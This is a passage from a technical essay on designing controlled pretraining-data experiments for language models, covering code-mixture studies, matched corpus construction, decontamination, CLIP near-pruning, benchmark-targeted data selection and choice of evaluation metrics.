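| Common morpheme (shared word parts) | −4.7 | −2.5 | – |

On the structural questions, code improved the scores and longer training on language did not, so the gain is fairly clearly due to code. The proportion of formulas with balanced brackets hardly changed, so the model was not just learning to write tidier formulas. On the lexical questions, adding code also improved the scores, but longer training on language alone produced almost all of the same gain (last column). Without that baseline, a researcher would have credited the gain to code.

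For English Passivization, even the baseline line falls as the run gets longer. The code models were still clearly worse. At 50% code the fitted lines give them an accuracy of 64%, against 82% for the baseline. (The levels are a better guide than the slopes here, because the two lines start from different values even though the model with no code is the same.)

The additive gain in arithmetic is about three times the competitive one, but without a baseline we can't tell how much of the difference comes from doubling the length of the run. The competitive result is therefore safer evidence that code helps with arithmetic. In that setting, accuracy peaked at 40 to 50% code and then tended to fall, which a straight-line fit doesn't show.

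Missing web text can't fully explain the drop in general knowledge performance. The competitive design removes half the web text, and many facts with it, but the additive models saw all 132 billion tokens of web text and still got slightly worse as code was added. Petty and colleagues suggest that the proportion of language matters as well as the amount.

They chose these tests to illustrate gains and losses, so they also checked all the BIG-bench tasks that did not involve programming. For each task, they fitted a line relating performance to the share of code, then shuffled the code shares among the results and refitted it to see what the slopes would look like if code had no effect. On multiple-choice tasks in the competitive design, the real slopes differed from the shuffled ones in variance (p = 0.0002) and in upper quartile, the value that the top quarter of slopes exceed (p = 0.005).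 The means (p = 0.10) and lower quartiles (p = 0.74) did not differ significantly.

Code therefore raised scores on some tasks and lowered them on others, and the change was clearest among the tasks that gained most. These results are not good evidence that code raises the average score, although Petty and colleagues conclude that it is "on balance helpful". A p-value of 0.10 doesn't show that the average effect is zero, either. The p-values may also be somewhat too small because every task was scored on the same models. An unusually good set of models at one mixture would shift many slopes together, and shuffling each task separately ignores that.

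### Other experiments with code

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, ran a competitive experiment on a similar scale. They trained six models with 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, with code shares of 0, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. The changes reported here are relative to the score of the model trained without code. Reasoning in ordinary language was best at 25% code, where it scored 3.4% higher. It stayed fairly steady up to 75% code and was 18.3% lower with only code. World knowledge fell as the code share rose, by 3.4% at 25%, 31% at 75% and 86% at 100%.

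Petty and colleagues found similar losses in knowledge. The best share of code for reasoning is less certain, because 25% was the smallest amount of code that Aryabumi and colleagues tried. The peak could lie anywhere between 0 and 50%. Liu and colleagues estimated from their collection of open models that about 8% is best if only language-inference tests matter.

Aryabumi and colleagues also report larger gains from a different comparison. One of their models trained on 200 billion tokens of code, then on 200 billion tokens of text with 10% code mixed in. It scored 8.8% higher on reasoning than a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text. About 55% of the two-stage model's data was code, yet a model trained for as long on a constant half-and-half mixture gained only 3.2%. So the order of the data, or something else about training in two stages, mattered more than the overall share of code.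 An experiment on composition has to keep the order the same in every arm.

*MathaMAGICal* (2026) describes a more extreme result with two very small models. One trained first on code and the other on web text, and then both had the same 800 steps of mathematics training. The code model answered 130 of 200 questions correctly, and the web-text model answered 26. The questions all came from one artificial kind of arithmetic, so the result is weak evidence about mathematics in general.

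The largest recent experiment suggests the opposite. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens, then trained one model on all of it and another on everything except the code. They increased the other sources proportionally to keep the number of training tokens the same. The model trained with code scored 14.4% lower on mathematics tests on average. It scored 22.6% lower on MATH, a set of competition problems, but almost the same on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

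The studies may disagree partly because they define code differently. Zhao and colleagues removed only standalone programs, stripped of comments, and kept pages that mix code with explanations. They argue that earlier studies credited code with gains that came from such mixed text, and note that Aryabumi and colleagues treated web-page markup as code. Some of the earlier results fit this argument. When Aryabumi and colleagues replaced 15% of a code-only corpus with notebooks, discussion threads and similar material, reasoning improved by 6.3%. But replacing just 10% with synthetic Python problems improved it by 9%, which fits less well unless those problems contain a lot of explanation.

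Displacement may explain another part. When Zhao and colleagues removed the code, the share of mathematics text rose. If a corpus is 20% code and 10% mathematics, removing the code raises mathematics to 12.5%, so the model sees a quarter more of it. The model without code could be better at mathematics simply because it saw more mathematics. Petty and colleagues replaced ordinary web pages, which contain little arithmetic, with code and found that it helped, so both results can be right. Zhao and colleagues describe what they measured as "fixed-budget substitution effects", but their conclusion that code "competes" with mathematics is easy to read as a claim about code alone.

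In another experiment with a more specific contrast, they replaced some of the mathematics text with mathematics laid out in explicit steps, keeping the total share of mathematics unchanged. Mathematics scores rose by 17.6% on average, while programming scores fell by about 1%. Neither change can therefore come from the amount of mathematics in the corpus.

### When the same source both helps and hurts

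Rubin (2026), in *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code*, varied what the added data displaced. In each run, 70% of the corpus was the same general Python code, and only the remaining 30%, the slice, changed. One source for the slice was OpenCodeInstruct, a collection of programming requests with answers. Another was a "curated" suite of 12 kinds of artificial puzzle, such as tracing a short program or planning a route through a grid. (A third source contained 15 standard test tasks, such as copying a sequence.)

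After pretraining, Rubin fine-tuned every model in the same way on OpenCodeInstruct and tested it on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. The score, pass@20, is the percentage of problems that the model solves at least once in 20 attempts.

| Contents of the slice | pass@20 | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| All OpenCodeInstruct | 19.5 | 32 |
| 25% puzzles, 75% OpenCodeInstruct | 22.6 | 37 |
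| 50% puzzles, 50% OpenCodeInstruct | 20.7 | 34 |
| 75% puzzles, 25% OpenCodeInstruct | 18.9 | 31 |
| All puzzles | 15.9 | 26 |
| Baseline: general Python only | 16.5 | 27 |

Replacing the first quarter of OpenCodeInstruct with puzzles raised the score by 3.1 points, but replacing the last quarter lowered it by 3.0. Filling the slice with puzzles instead of general Python lowered it by 0.6. A researcher who ran only one of these comparisons would have reported that the puzzles help, hurt or make no difference, depending on which one they ran.

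The evidence for the curve itself is modest. The gain of 3.1 points is five problems, and the all-puzzle slice differs from the baseline by one problem. Rubin compared three of the mixed slices with the baseline, resampling the test problems to estimate the uncertainty, and the intervals for all three differences included zero. A stricter version of the score, with 5 attempts instead of 20, did separate the best mixture from its two neighbours. However, resampling problems does not measure how much the score would change if the same mixture were retrained with another seed, and Rubin reports no such repeats.

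The experiment also helps check whether falling loss on a source is a good sign of the source's value. Developers sometimes treat it as one because it is much easier to see whether a model is learning a source than whether the source helps with something else. Rubin calls a task teachable if training on more examples of it makes the model better at that same task. A source transfers if raising its share improves a different, downstream task.

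Rubin measured teachability by comparing nine runs for each artificial task. The number of examples typically varied about fourfold across these runs, and Rubin checked whether the loss on the task fell further in runs with more examples. It did for 10 of the 12 curated puzzles but only 4 of the 15 standard test tasks. After a correction for the number of tests, the effect held for six of the puzzles and two of the test tasks. The curated puzzles were more teachable by this measure, but a slice made up entirely of them gave the lowest score in the table.

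An automatic scheduler made the same mistake on a larger scale. It repeatedly gave more of the slice to the tasks whose loss it predicted would fall most. In all three runs where it could change the sources' shares, it cut OpenCodeInstruct to below 5% of the slice within the first 5,000 of 60,000 steps. The resulting models scored 2.4 to 11 points lower than models trained on the corresponding fixed mixtures.

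This matters for the similarity hypothesis, which is about transfer. Adding text that resembles a benchmark will probably make the model better at predicting that text, but it won't necessarily help the model answer more of the benchmark's questions. Rubin's results give the hypothesis some support, since OpenCodeInstruct, the source most like HumanEval, did better alone than the puzzles did, but the best slice wasn't the one most similar to the test. The comparison also favored OpenCodeInstruct because the models saw the same collection again during fine-tuning.

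### Two arms, a dose series or a grid

Two arms are enough to test whether a particular substitution has an effect or to find out which of two existing corpora is better. The remaining computing time can go into extra seeds. With 12 runs, for example, each arm gets six seeds.

A dose series trains models at several shares of one source, as Aryabumi and colleagues did. It is the right choice for deciding how much of a source to use, or when there is reason to expect that the source will help in small amounts but hurt in large ones. The added data should replace the same source at every step, since otherwise a bend in the curve could come from a change in what is being replaced. The series should include a share of zero, and its steps should be closest together where the best share is likely to be. Twelve runs allow four shares with three seeds each.

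A grid varies several sources at once. It is necessary only when the effect of one source may depend on the share of another, or when researchers haven't decided which source should shrink. The number of mixtures grows quickly with the number of sources. In steps of 25 percentage points, there are 15 possible mixtures of three sources, which is how many Rubin trained, 35 of four and 70 of five. Twelve runs would be too few to train on each mixture once in even the smallest of these grids, although researchers can fit a surface to the results from the mixtures they have tried and use it to predict the others.

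A study can use many mixtures and still be unable to separate the effects of the sources. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models on nine mixtures of web text (25, 45 or 65%), code, and reference material such as Wikipedia, to test whether scores after pretraining predict scores after fine-tuning. The design suits that purpose but is less suited to measuring the effect of code, because the share of web text changes at the same time.

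A first test of the similarity hypothesis usually works best with two arms that differ by a moderate change in one source's share, with a named source reduced to make room for it. If the arms score differently, a dose series can show how the effect grows. A third arm at an intermediate share is worth running if they score the same, because a source that helps in small amounts and hurts in large ones can give the same score at both ends.

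## Building corpora that differ in one respect

The amount of code in a corpus is easy to vary because code comes from its own source. Text that resembles a particular task is harder to vary because it is scattered across the web. To find pages that look like a chemistry exam, for example, researchers have to rate every document for similarity to the exam. The pages they select will also differ from the rest in other ways. They may be shorter, better written or more recent, and any of these differences could change a model's score.

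A hypothetical study might test whether training on text that resembles a chemistry exam raises scores on that exam. The team has a pool of web pages with 1 trillion tokens and uses 100 billion for training in each arm. The arms share 90 billion tokens. The other 10 billion come from exam-like pages in the test arm and from other pages in the control arm.

### Scoring the documents

The team first scores every page by how similar its word frequencies or its embedding are to those of exam questions. It should use practice questions for this, because if it uses the test questions, the highest scores may go to pages that contain the test itself.

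The main risk is that the score used to select documents measures something other than the intended property. Developers often filter a corpus with a classifier, a small model trained to distinguish a set of good documents from ordinary web pages. According to *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), these filters work because they discard the worst pages, and the pages they keep do not especially resemble the good set. The classifiers also had biases related to document length. Even when they were trained on benchmark text, the pages they rated highest were not always the closest to the benchmarks when compared by embeddings.

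A second, different kind of similarity measure will usually expose this mistake. If the chosen pages are no closer to the exam than random pages by that measure, the arms may not differ in similarity, and equal exam scores would not count against the hypothesis. Reading a few dozen of the chosen pages also helps.

### Removing, adding and refilling

The team can remove exam-like pages from an ordinary corpus to test whether the model needs them, or add more to test whether extra ones help. The two tests can give different answers if the corpus already has plenty of these pages. Nadkarni and colleagues added and removed documents about particular facts. Both changes had consistent effects, but adding documents did not guarantee that a model learned a fact, and removing them did not always stop it from learning one.

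Incomplete removal is easy to miss. If the team deletes every page with a similarity above 0.8, the model can still learn the same chemistry from pages at 0.79. The exam score will barely fall, and the team may wrongly conclude that similarity doesn't matter. To catch this, the team should compare the similarity scores of the two finished corpora, including the number of fairly similar pages in each.

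Both arms need the same number of tokens, which equal numbers of documents will not ensure. If exam-like pages average 500 tokens and other pages average 1,000, then 10 million exam-like pages supply 5 billion tokens, while 10 million other pages supply 10 billion. Unless the team adds documents to the smaller arm to make up the difference, its model will train for less time, as in the deletion experiment by Kandpal and colleagues, and will tend to do worse on unrelated tests as well as on the exam.

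The refill has to consist of new pages. If the pool holds only 2.5 billion tokens of exam-like text, the team could reach 10 billion by using each page four times, but then the arms would differ in repetition as well as similarity to the exam. The repetition could show up as unusually low loss on the repeated pages without a matching improvement on new pages of the same kind. Changing only 2.5 billion tokens in each arm would test a smaller difference but avoid this problem.

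### Removing test questions

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. Selecting pages by their similarity to an exam makes it worse, because pages that quote the exam are among the most similar. Suppose 1,000 pages in the pool quote exam questions. A random sample of 10 billion tokens, 1% of the pool, would include about 10 of those pages, while the 10 billion tokens most similar to the exam could include nearly all of them.

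Quality filters carry a similar risk. For *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of English and French models, researchers hid 35 benchmark documents in a large web corpus and ranked all the documents with four quality classifiers. The classifiers that selected more efficient training data generally ranked the hidden documents higher.

The usual way to remove benchmark items from training data is to search for overlapping text. *K2-Horizon* (2026) split each benchmark item into a question, an answer and any accompanying passage, scored the training documents for overlap, and removed every document that scored 0.85 or higher. In the data that had finished processing, the search found 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents. It does not find paraphrased or translated items.

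The chemistry team should run the same search on both arms and then refill them again, since the exam-like arm will probably lose more pages. Any remaining leaks will tend to raise scores mostly on the leaked questions. The team can look for this by rescoring both arms without the questions the search matched. This check will also miss paraphrased questions, so a stronger test is an exam written after the newest page in the pool.

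### Checking what else changed

The last step is to compare the arms on properties the team did not mean to change. The table gives invented figures for the 10 billion tokens that differ between arms. The random control contains pages drawn from the whole pool, and the matched control contains pages that are unlike the exam but otherwise resemble the exam-like pages.

| Property | Exam-like pages | Random control | Matched control |
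|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the exam | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Average length in tokens | 500 | 1,000 | 510 |
| Average quality score | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| From question-and-answer sites | 24% | 6% | 23% |
| From 2020 or later | 58% | 41% | 57% |
| Near-duplicates of other pages | 12% | 5% | 12% |

If the exam-like arm beats the random control, similarity to the exam is only one possible reason. The exam-like pages may also be better written, which would probably raise scores on a history exam too. Pages from question-and-answer sites might help with short questions on any subject, and recent pages might help with questions about recent events. A model trained on shorter pages gets less practice with long passages, which might lower its scores on reading tests. Duplicates leave the model with fewer distinct pages, which has the same effects as repetition. Most of these mismatches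 would affect tests unrelated to chemistry, so the team should give both models a few such tests.

A matched control is an arm that changes as much data as the test arm, using documents that differ from the test arm's only in the property under test. To build one, the team can match each exam-like page with a page that has low similarity to the exam but the same source, year and number of copies, and about the same length and quality score. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses a simple version of this method to study whether models learn grammatical rules from sentences that do not show those rules directly. For each rule, the researchers selected the 60,000 indirect sentences with the greatest estimated influence on the model, about 2.5% of the corpus. They matched each one with a random sentence of the same length and with similarly common words. A second control group of 60,000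 sentences shared vocabulary with the test items. Retraining without each group in turn separates the effect of influence from the effects of length, word frequency and shared words.

Random assignment is better than matching where it is possible. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of how to tell whether a model has trained on a document, paired documents by source, length and how well an earlier checkpoint predicted them, then used a coin flip to choose which document in each pair went into the training data. Random assignment balances even unmeasured properties on average. But researchers can't randomly assign whether a page resembles a chemistry exam, so a test of similarity has to rely on matching, which may leave some unmeasured difference.

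Matching can also go too far. If the control pages are also about chemistry, the experiment tests only whether text with the exam's format and wording helps. This narrower question may be useful, but a null result would not mean that chemistry pages are useless. The team should decide beforehand which properties count as part of similarity and match on the others.

### Removing close neighbours from an image corpus

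The clearest causal test of how similarity between training and test images affects performance uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP classifies a picture by choosing the caption that fits best, such as "a photo of a dog". Models trained on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million labelled images, mostly photographs, do badly at recognising the same kinds of object in sketches. CLIP does much better, but its training images, taken from the web, include many sketches. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested whether similar training images explain the difference in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023).

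One study measured how similar each test image was to its nearest neighbour in a corpus of about 200 million web images, using the cosine between image embeddings. CLIP's accuracy was 35% on sketches without close neighbours (a similarity of 0.38) and 69% on sketches with duplicates in the corpus. As with text, difficulty could explain this correlation, since a sketch unlike anything on the web may simply be hard to recognise.

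The researchers retrained CLIP after removing 50, 100 or 150 million images from its training corpus. Near-pruning removed the images most similar to the test set first, far-pruning removed the least similar first, and random pruning ignored similarity. Accuracy fell much faster with near-pruning than with random pruning. Far-pruning barely reduced accuracy until fewer than 100 million images remained. A model trained on the 100 million images closest to the test sketches scored 50.2% on them, while the model trained on the full corpus scored 48.6%.

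Random pruning controls for corpus size but not for image quality, because near-pruning might have removed the images most useful for any task. To check, the researchers tested the same models on two sets of digit images that look very different from ImageNet. This time near-pruning raised accuracy in several cases and far-pruning lowered it, so near-pruning had not simply removed the best images.

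For the main experiment they used a more precise rule. If a test image tᵢ has a similarity of sᵢ to its nearest neighbour in ImageNet, they deleted every web image x for which s(tᵢ, x) > sᵢ. For example, if the ImageNet image closest to a sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.6, the rule deletes every web image that is more similar to the sketch than that. They also added ImageNet to the corpus, so each test image's nearest neighbour in the pruned corpus was exactly as close as its nearest neighbour in ImageNet. The table gives accuracy after retraining, in percent. Renditions include paintings and cartoons, and ObjectNet shows objects in unusual positions.

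| Training corpus | Images removed | ImageNet test photographs | Sketches | Renditions | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web images plus ImageNet | None | 68.66 | 50.21 | 72.90 | 43.99 |
| Pruned for the photographs | 0.4 million | 68.62 | 49.58 | 72.74 | 45.08 |
| Pruned for the sketches | 8.3 million | 68.34 | 44.78 | 69.35 | 44.12 |
| Pruned for the renditions | 5.7 million | 68.71 | 46.92 | 69.48 | 45.08 |
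| Pruned for six test sets at once | 12.4 million | 68.05 | 44.12 | 67.88 | 44.39 |

Removing 8.3 million images, about 4% of the corpus, lowered accuracy on sketches by 5.4 points. This drop is probably more than noise. In the second row, accuracy on ObjectNet rose by 1.1 points after 0.2% of the images were removed. Such a small removal can hardly have improved accuracy, so the rise suggests how large chance differences are. The table has no control in which the same number of images were removed at random, but far-pruning removed half the corpus without lowering accuracy on sketches, so the slightly smaller corpus is unlikely to explain the drop.

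The pruned CLIP still got 44.8% on sketches. A model trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on photographs would get about 14%, judging by the usual relation between the two scores. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that highly similar images contribute to CLIP's performance but are not the main reason for it.

The weakness of this conclusion is that the rule equalises only the nearest neighbour of each test image, not the number of fairly similar images. After pruning for sketches, the web corpus still had 8.9 million images with similarity above 90% of the limit, while ImageNet had 131,000.

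In a later study by some of the same researchers, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions and found about 11 million renditions still in the corpus that had been "pruned for six test sets". A CLIP model they trained on 57 million photographs alone scored 17.8% on renditions, while one trained on 57 million random web images scored 39.6%. Replacing 13 million of the photographs with renditions is a cleaner comparison, because the random sample also included many images that the classifier could not place. This replacement raised accuracy on renditions from 17.8% to 40.8% and lowered accuracy on photographs only from 39.7% to 39.0%.

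CLIP lost a few points of accuracy in the study that removed the closest matches to the test images, but it lost more than half its accuracy on renditions in the study that removed renditions. A text experiment could also remove too little. If the chemistry team deleted near copies of exam questions but kept every chemistry textbook, it would learn only what the near copies contribute.

### Selecting pages that resemble benchmarks

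The nearest counterpart for language models is benchmark-targeted ranking, or BETR, which researchers at Apple introduced in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). It has three steps:

1. Take a sample of 10 million web documents and compute an embedding for each, and for each of more than 14,000 benchmark questions joined to their answers. The questions come from the benchmarks' training sets, which are separate from the test questions.
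2. For each benchmark question, rank the sampled documents by similarity. A document's score is the best rank it gets for any question, so a page very close to one question beats a page moderately close to many.
3. Train a fast classifier to predict which documents are in the top 10%, apply it to the whole pool, and keep the highest-scoring documents until they make up 10% of the tokens.

To test BETR, a method for selecting pretraining data, researchers trained over 500 models, with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters, on data selected in different ways from two pools of web text. Ten benchmarks served as both targets for data selection and tests of the models. The researchers compared methods by a compute multiplier, which is 2 if a method reaches the same score with half the computation. BETR's multiplier was 2.1 (1.8 on one pool and 2.5 on the other) over DCLM-Baseline, a strong existing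 filter, and 4.7 over unfiltered data.

They also targeted one benchmark at a time. The table shows some of the resulting scores for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 140 billion tokens.

| Benchmark targeted | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | Lambada | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unfiltered) | 72.3 | 56.1 | 71.2 | 27.4 | 33.7 |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 81.1 | 58.4 | 63.2 | 48.1 | 25.7 |
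| HellaSwag | 74.1 | 61.5 | 68.2 | 28.7 | 15.6 |
| Lambada | 63.7 | 53.1 | 75.5 | 26.2 | 25.5 |
| MMLU | 78.6 | 50.8 | 59.2 | 53.0 | 25.3 |
| TriviaQA | 76.6 | 50.4 | 67.0 | 42.2 | 48.8 |
| All ten benchmarks | 79.7 | 59.9 | 74.0 | 48.9 | 40.4 |

In every column, the model whose data targeted that benchmark scores best. This is strong evidence that similarity between the training data and the benchmark matters, because general data quality can't explain it. The ARC-Easy model beats the Lambada model by 17.4 points on ARC-Easy but loses to it by 12.3 on Lambada. If its data were simply better, it would have won both. Chance is also an implausible explanation, because ten repeat runs with data targeting all the benchmarks had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 points on any benchmark.

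Next, the researchers targeted 39 benchmarks that did not overlap with the ten. A model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens selected this way from DCLM-RefinedWeb, one of the two pools, averaged 65.0 on the ten, about the same as DCLM-Baseline's 64.8. Targeting the ten directly gave 66.5. On the 39, targeting them gave 46.4 and DCLM-Baseline 46.3, but targeting the ten gave 44.2, no better than using unfiltered data. With Nemotron-CC, the other pool, targeting the ten raised the average on the 39 from 45.0 to 48.5, but DCLM-Baseline reached 50.4. Selecting data for a small set of popular benchmarks therefore raised scores on other benchmarks less than a general filter did.

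Larger models needed less filtering. The researchers tried keeping 3, 10, 30 and 100% of the tokens in Nemotron-CC and fitted a formula for the best percentage:

F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. According to the formula, ten times as much computation multiplies the best percentage by about 1.8. Among the four options, 3% was best at 10²⁰ operations and 30% at 10²³. The increase was slower on DCLM-RefinedWeb, where the best option at 10²³ operations was still 10%. A very narrow selection gains similarity but loses variety, and larger models seem to benefit more from variety. An experiment that compares only a narrow corpus with a broad one can therefore produce different results at different model sizes.

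### How much of the gain is similarity?

BETR may select for quality or format as well as similarity. A page that resembles a trivia question might also be clearly written and full of facts, which could help with many other tasks. Scores on the 39 other benchmarks can roughly separate these effects. The table shows the average score on the ten main benchmarks.

| Pool and training length | Unfiltered | Targeting the other 39 | Targeting the ten |
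|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-RefinedWeb, 140 billion tokens | 56.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 |
| DCLM-RefinedWeb, 1.4 trillion tokens | 63.3 | 65.0 | 66.5 |
| Nemotron-CC, 140 billion tokens | 59.5 | 63.1 | 64.6 |
| Nemotron-CC, 1.4 trillion tokens | 64.9 | 66.6 | 67.5 |

Targeting the ten benchmarks adds 0.9 to 1.5 points over targeting the other 39, which is between about a fifth and a half of the total gain over unfiltered data. The rest could come from better writing, a question-and-answer format or similarity between the two sets of benchmarks. Similarity therefore probably accounts for more of the gain than this fraction, but we can't tell how much more.

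Format seems to matter. When the researchers targeted a collection of mathematics questions instead of benchmarks, the average score on the ten benchmarks rose from 56.0 to 60.4, although few of the test questions involve mathematics. Targeting Wikipedia left the average at 55.9, and targeting code from GitHub lowered it to 52.3. But format is not the whole explanation. A classifier trained to tell benchmark questions from web pages was right 99.5% of the time, presumably because the two look different. Selecting pages with that classifier gave an average of 59.7, compared with 62.3 for BETR.

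In a more tightly controlled test, Kim and colleagues ranked the documents in a single corpus by how much each brought the corpus's word frequencies closer to those of seven target benchmarks. They then trained 1.34-billion-parameter models on 70 billion tokens from the top 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the ranking, or from the whole corpus, with three seeds for each. With DCLM as the corpus, the average score on the seven targets rose each time the share shrank. The average on four other benchmarks showed no trend, although a general improvement in data quality should have raised it too.

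On FineWeb-Edu, keeping only the top 20% of pages raised the target average by 2.8 points, but 2.0 of those points came from discarding the lowest-ranked fifth. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from removing poor pages, as in the research on quality filters.

They also used two controls of equal size: a random sample and a sample chosen with DSIR, an existing method that selects documents whose words and short phrases resemble the target. With FineWeb-Edu, the target average was 59.1 for the random sample, 60.2 for DSIR and 61.9 for their own filter. DSIR did worse than the random sample on the four other benchmarks. The researchers attribute much of DSIR's shortfall on the targets to a bias in its scores related to document length. Comparing the finished corpora should catch this kind of mismatch.

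Contamination accounts for little of the gain in these experiments. When Kim and colleagues removed DCLM documents that overlapped with the benchmarks, selected again and retrained, the gain over the random sample fell from 4.1 to 3.4 points. The drop could be an effect of leaked questions or noise. For BETR, the average was 62.3 with overlapping text removed and 62.5 with it left in. The Apple researchers did not clean the Nemotron-CC pool because it includes text rephrased by a language model, which their search could not match.

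### Why these results do not contradict the missing correlation

BETR varies the corpus and keeps the tasks fixed. Yauney and colleagues did the reverse and found no reliable correlation.

The model whose data targeted TriviaQA shows how both results can be right. Selecting data similar to TriviaQA raised the TriviaQA score by 15.1 points, from 33.7 with the unfiltered corpus to 48.8. The model still scored higher on ARC-Easy (76.6), which its corpus resembled less, because TriviaQA has no answer options to choose from and is harder for these models. Someone who saw only this model's two scores might wrongly conclude that similarity is useless or even harmful.

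The benefit also varies between tasks. On one pool, BETR's compute multiplier over unfiltered data ranged from 1.8 for WinoGrande, a test of resolving pronouns, to 10.4 for ARC-Easy. Unequal benefits, like unequal difficulty, can hide the relation when comparing across benchmarks.

### Changing how a fact is presented

Corpora can also be built to differ in a property other than similarity, such as how they express a general fact. In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) invented two kinds of thing, valins, which are poor, and pezzdens, which are fast, and inserted stories about them into a collection of simple children's stories. One type of story just repeated the rule, for example that valins are poor. A second described several poor valins with different names and appearances, and a third described a valin who was not poor. A fourth gave a circumstance that made the rule apply, such as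 a flood that left valins poor, and a fifth gave one that made it fail, such as winning a prize.

The researchers kept the stories alike in other ways. Each had four paragraphs and 220 to 350 words, and used required words from the same lists. A language model checked that each story was of the intended type and rewrote those that were not. They also removed words such as "fast" and "faster" from the original collection, so that only the inserted stories could teach the rule.

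A 68-million-parameter model was trained on each version and tested on the probabilities it gave to the key word after different prompts. "Poor" should be most likely after "The valins with no money are", less likely, and about equally so, after "The valins are" and "The short valins are", less likely still after "The valins with a lot of money are", and least likely after "The rich valins are". The pass rate is the fraction of comparisons between neighbouring prompts that come out in the right order. It was 0.51 with a mixture of all the story types in random order. The table shows how much lower it was in the other arms.

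| Stories in the corpus | Difference from the mixture | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All types, ordered from easy to hard | −0.016 | −0.040 to +0.017 |
| Rule depends on circumstances | −0.020 | −0.035 to −0.002 |
| Rule repeated | −0.039 | −0.060 to −0.012 |
| Varied individual examples | −0.060 | −0.078 to −0.033 |
| Exceptions | −0.104 | −0.130 to −0.081 |

Mun and colleagues conclude that a diverse mixture works best, but their collections differ in size as well as diversity. The models trained on a single type of story went through their data four times, while those trained on all types went through a larger collection once. The mixture could have done better because it contained more distinct stories. A fairer comparison would cut the mixture to the size of the other collections and repeat it four times too. The intervals are also too narrow for comparing the collections, because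 they reflect variation among checkpoints late in a single run and not how much the results would change with another seed.

Comparing two arms that each had a single kind of material avoids unequal repetition, and the differences are much larger. The model that saw the rule repeated passed 90% of the comparisons between the plain prompt and one with an irrelevant detail, such as being short, but only 3% of those where a circumstance should have made the feature more likely. The model that saw the rule depend on circumstances passed 35% and 62%, respectively. The two arms are only about two percentage points apart when averaged over all the comparisons.

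## Choosing what to measure and at which stage

An average score can hide a real difference between two arms, as it nearly did for Mun and colleagues, so an experimenter has to choose the score as carefully as the corpora. The stage at which the models are measured also matters, because a difference found straight after pretraining may shrink, grow or reverse during the training that turns them into assistants.

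### Floors and ceilings

Suppose a model has learned the answers to 4% of the questions on a four-option test and picks at random on the rest. It gets a quarter of the rest right, so it scores 28%. A corpus that doubled that 4% to 8% would raise the score only to 31%. On a 200-question test that is six more right answers, which could easily be run-to-run noise. At the top of the scale, a model that already scores 97% can gain at most 3 points from any corpus.

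Small models often score near chance on benchmarks. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 56 open models and found that MMLU scores stayed near chance up to about 10²² operations of pretraining compute, roughly what Pythia-6.9B used. The models in most of the code experiments had fewer than half a billion parameters, so MMLU would probably have been useless for evaluating them.

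O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) planned around this problem in *Deep Ignorance*, which tested whether removing text about potentially dangerous biology from a corpus keeps a model ignorant of the subject. They trained their 6.9-billion-parameter models only long enough for the unfiltered one to reach about 50% on WMDP-Bio, a four-option multiple-choice test of such knowledge, and used the rest of their compute to train filtered versions.

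They also found that it was possible to score well above 25% on the test without the relevant knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, and three other language models scored 50 to 55% when given the answer options without the questions. O'Brien and colleagues set aside the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly this way. Their stronger filter lowered accuracy by 24 points on those questions but by only 8.5 on the remaining 868. The guessable questions may be easier in other ways too, but the 8.5-point drop is the safer estimate of how much knowledge the model lost.

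### Accuracy, probability and margin

Accuracy can also miss an effect because it depends only on which answer comes first. A finer measure starts from the log-probability ℓ(a) of each answer and converts it to a share of the total for all the options:

p(a) = exp ℓ(a) / Σ_b exp ℓ(b)

The probability of the correct answer is the p for that answer, averaged over the questions. The margin is the correct answer's p minus the highest p among the wrong answers, so it is positive when the model gets the question right and negative when it gets it wrong. Here is one invented question, with A as the correct answer, for models trained on three corpora.

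| Corpus | A (correct) | B | C | D | Right? | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.15 | No | −0.25 |
| First test corpus | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.10 | No | −0.10 |
| Second test corpus | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.05 | No | −0.32 |

All three models choose B, which is wrong, so accuracy is the same. The first test corpus raises both the probability of the correct answer and its margin relative to B. The second also raises the probability, but only because the model has learned to rule out C and D. That model favors B over the correct answer more strongly, so the margin falls.

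Converting to shares matters most in the cloze format. A model trained on many quizzes may give short phrases a higher probability after the word "Answer:", which raises the probability of every option. If the raw probability of the right answer rises from 0.002 to 0.006 while those of the wrong answers also triple, the model has learned something about quizzes but nothing about the question, and the shares stay the same.

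Scoring by probability does not help if the model cannot use the test's format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rescored MMLU with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, performance still stayed flat for a long stretch and then improved sharply. Switching to the cloze format made the improvement smoother, even with plain accuracy. One reason is that small models tend to answer multiple-choice questions with the letter A regardless of the question. For small models, it is usually best to use cloze questions and report the probability of the correct answer as the main measure, alongside the margin and accuracy. This does not settle which measure best predicts the results of larger runs.

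### Target tasks and control tasks

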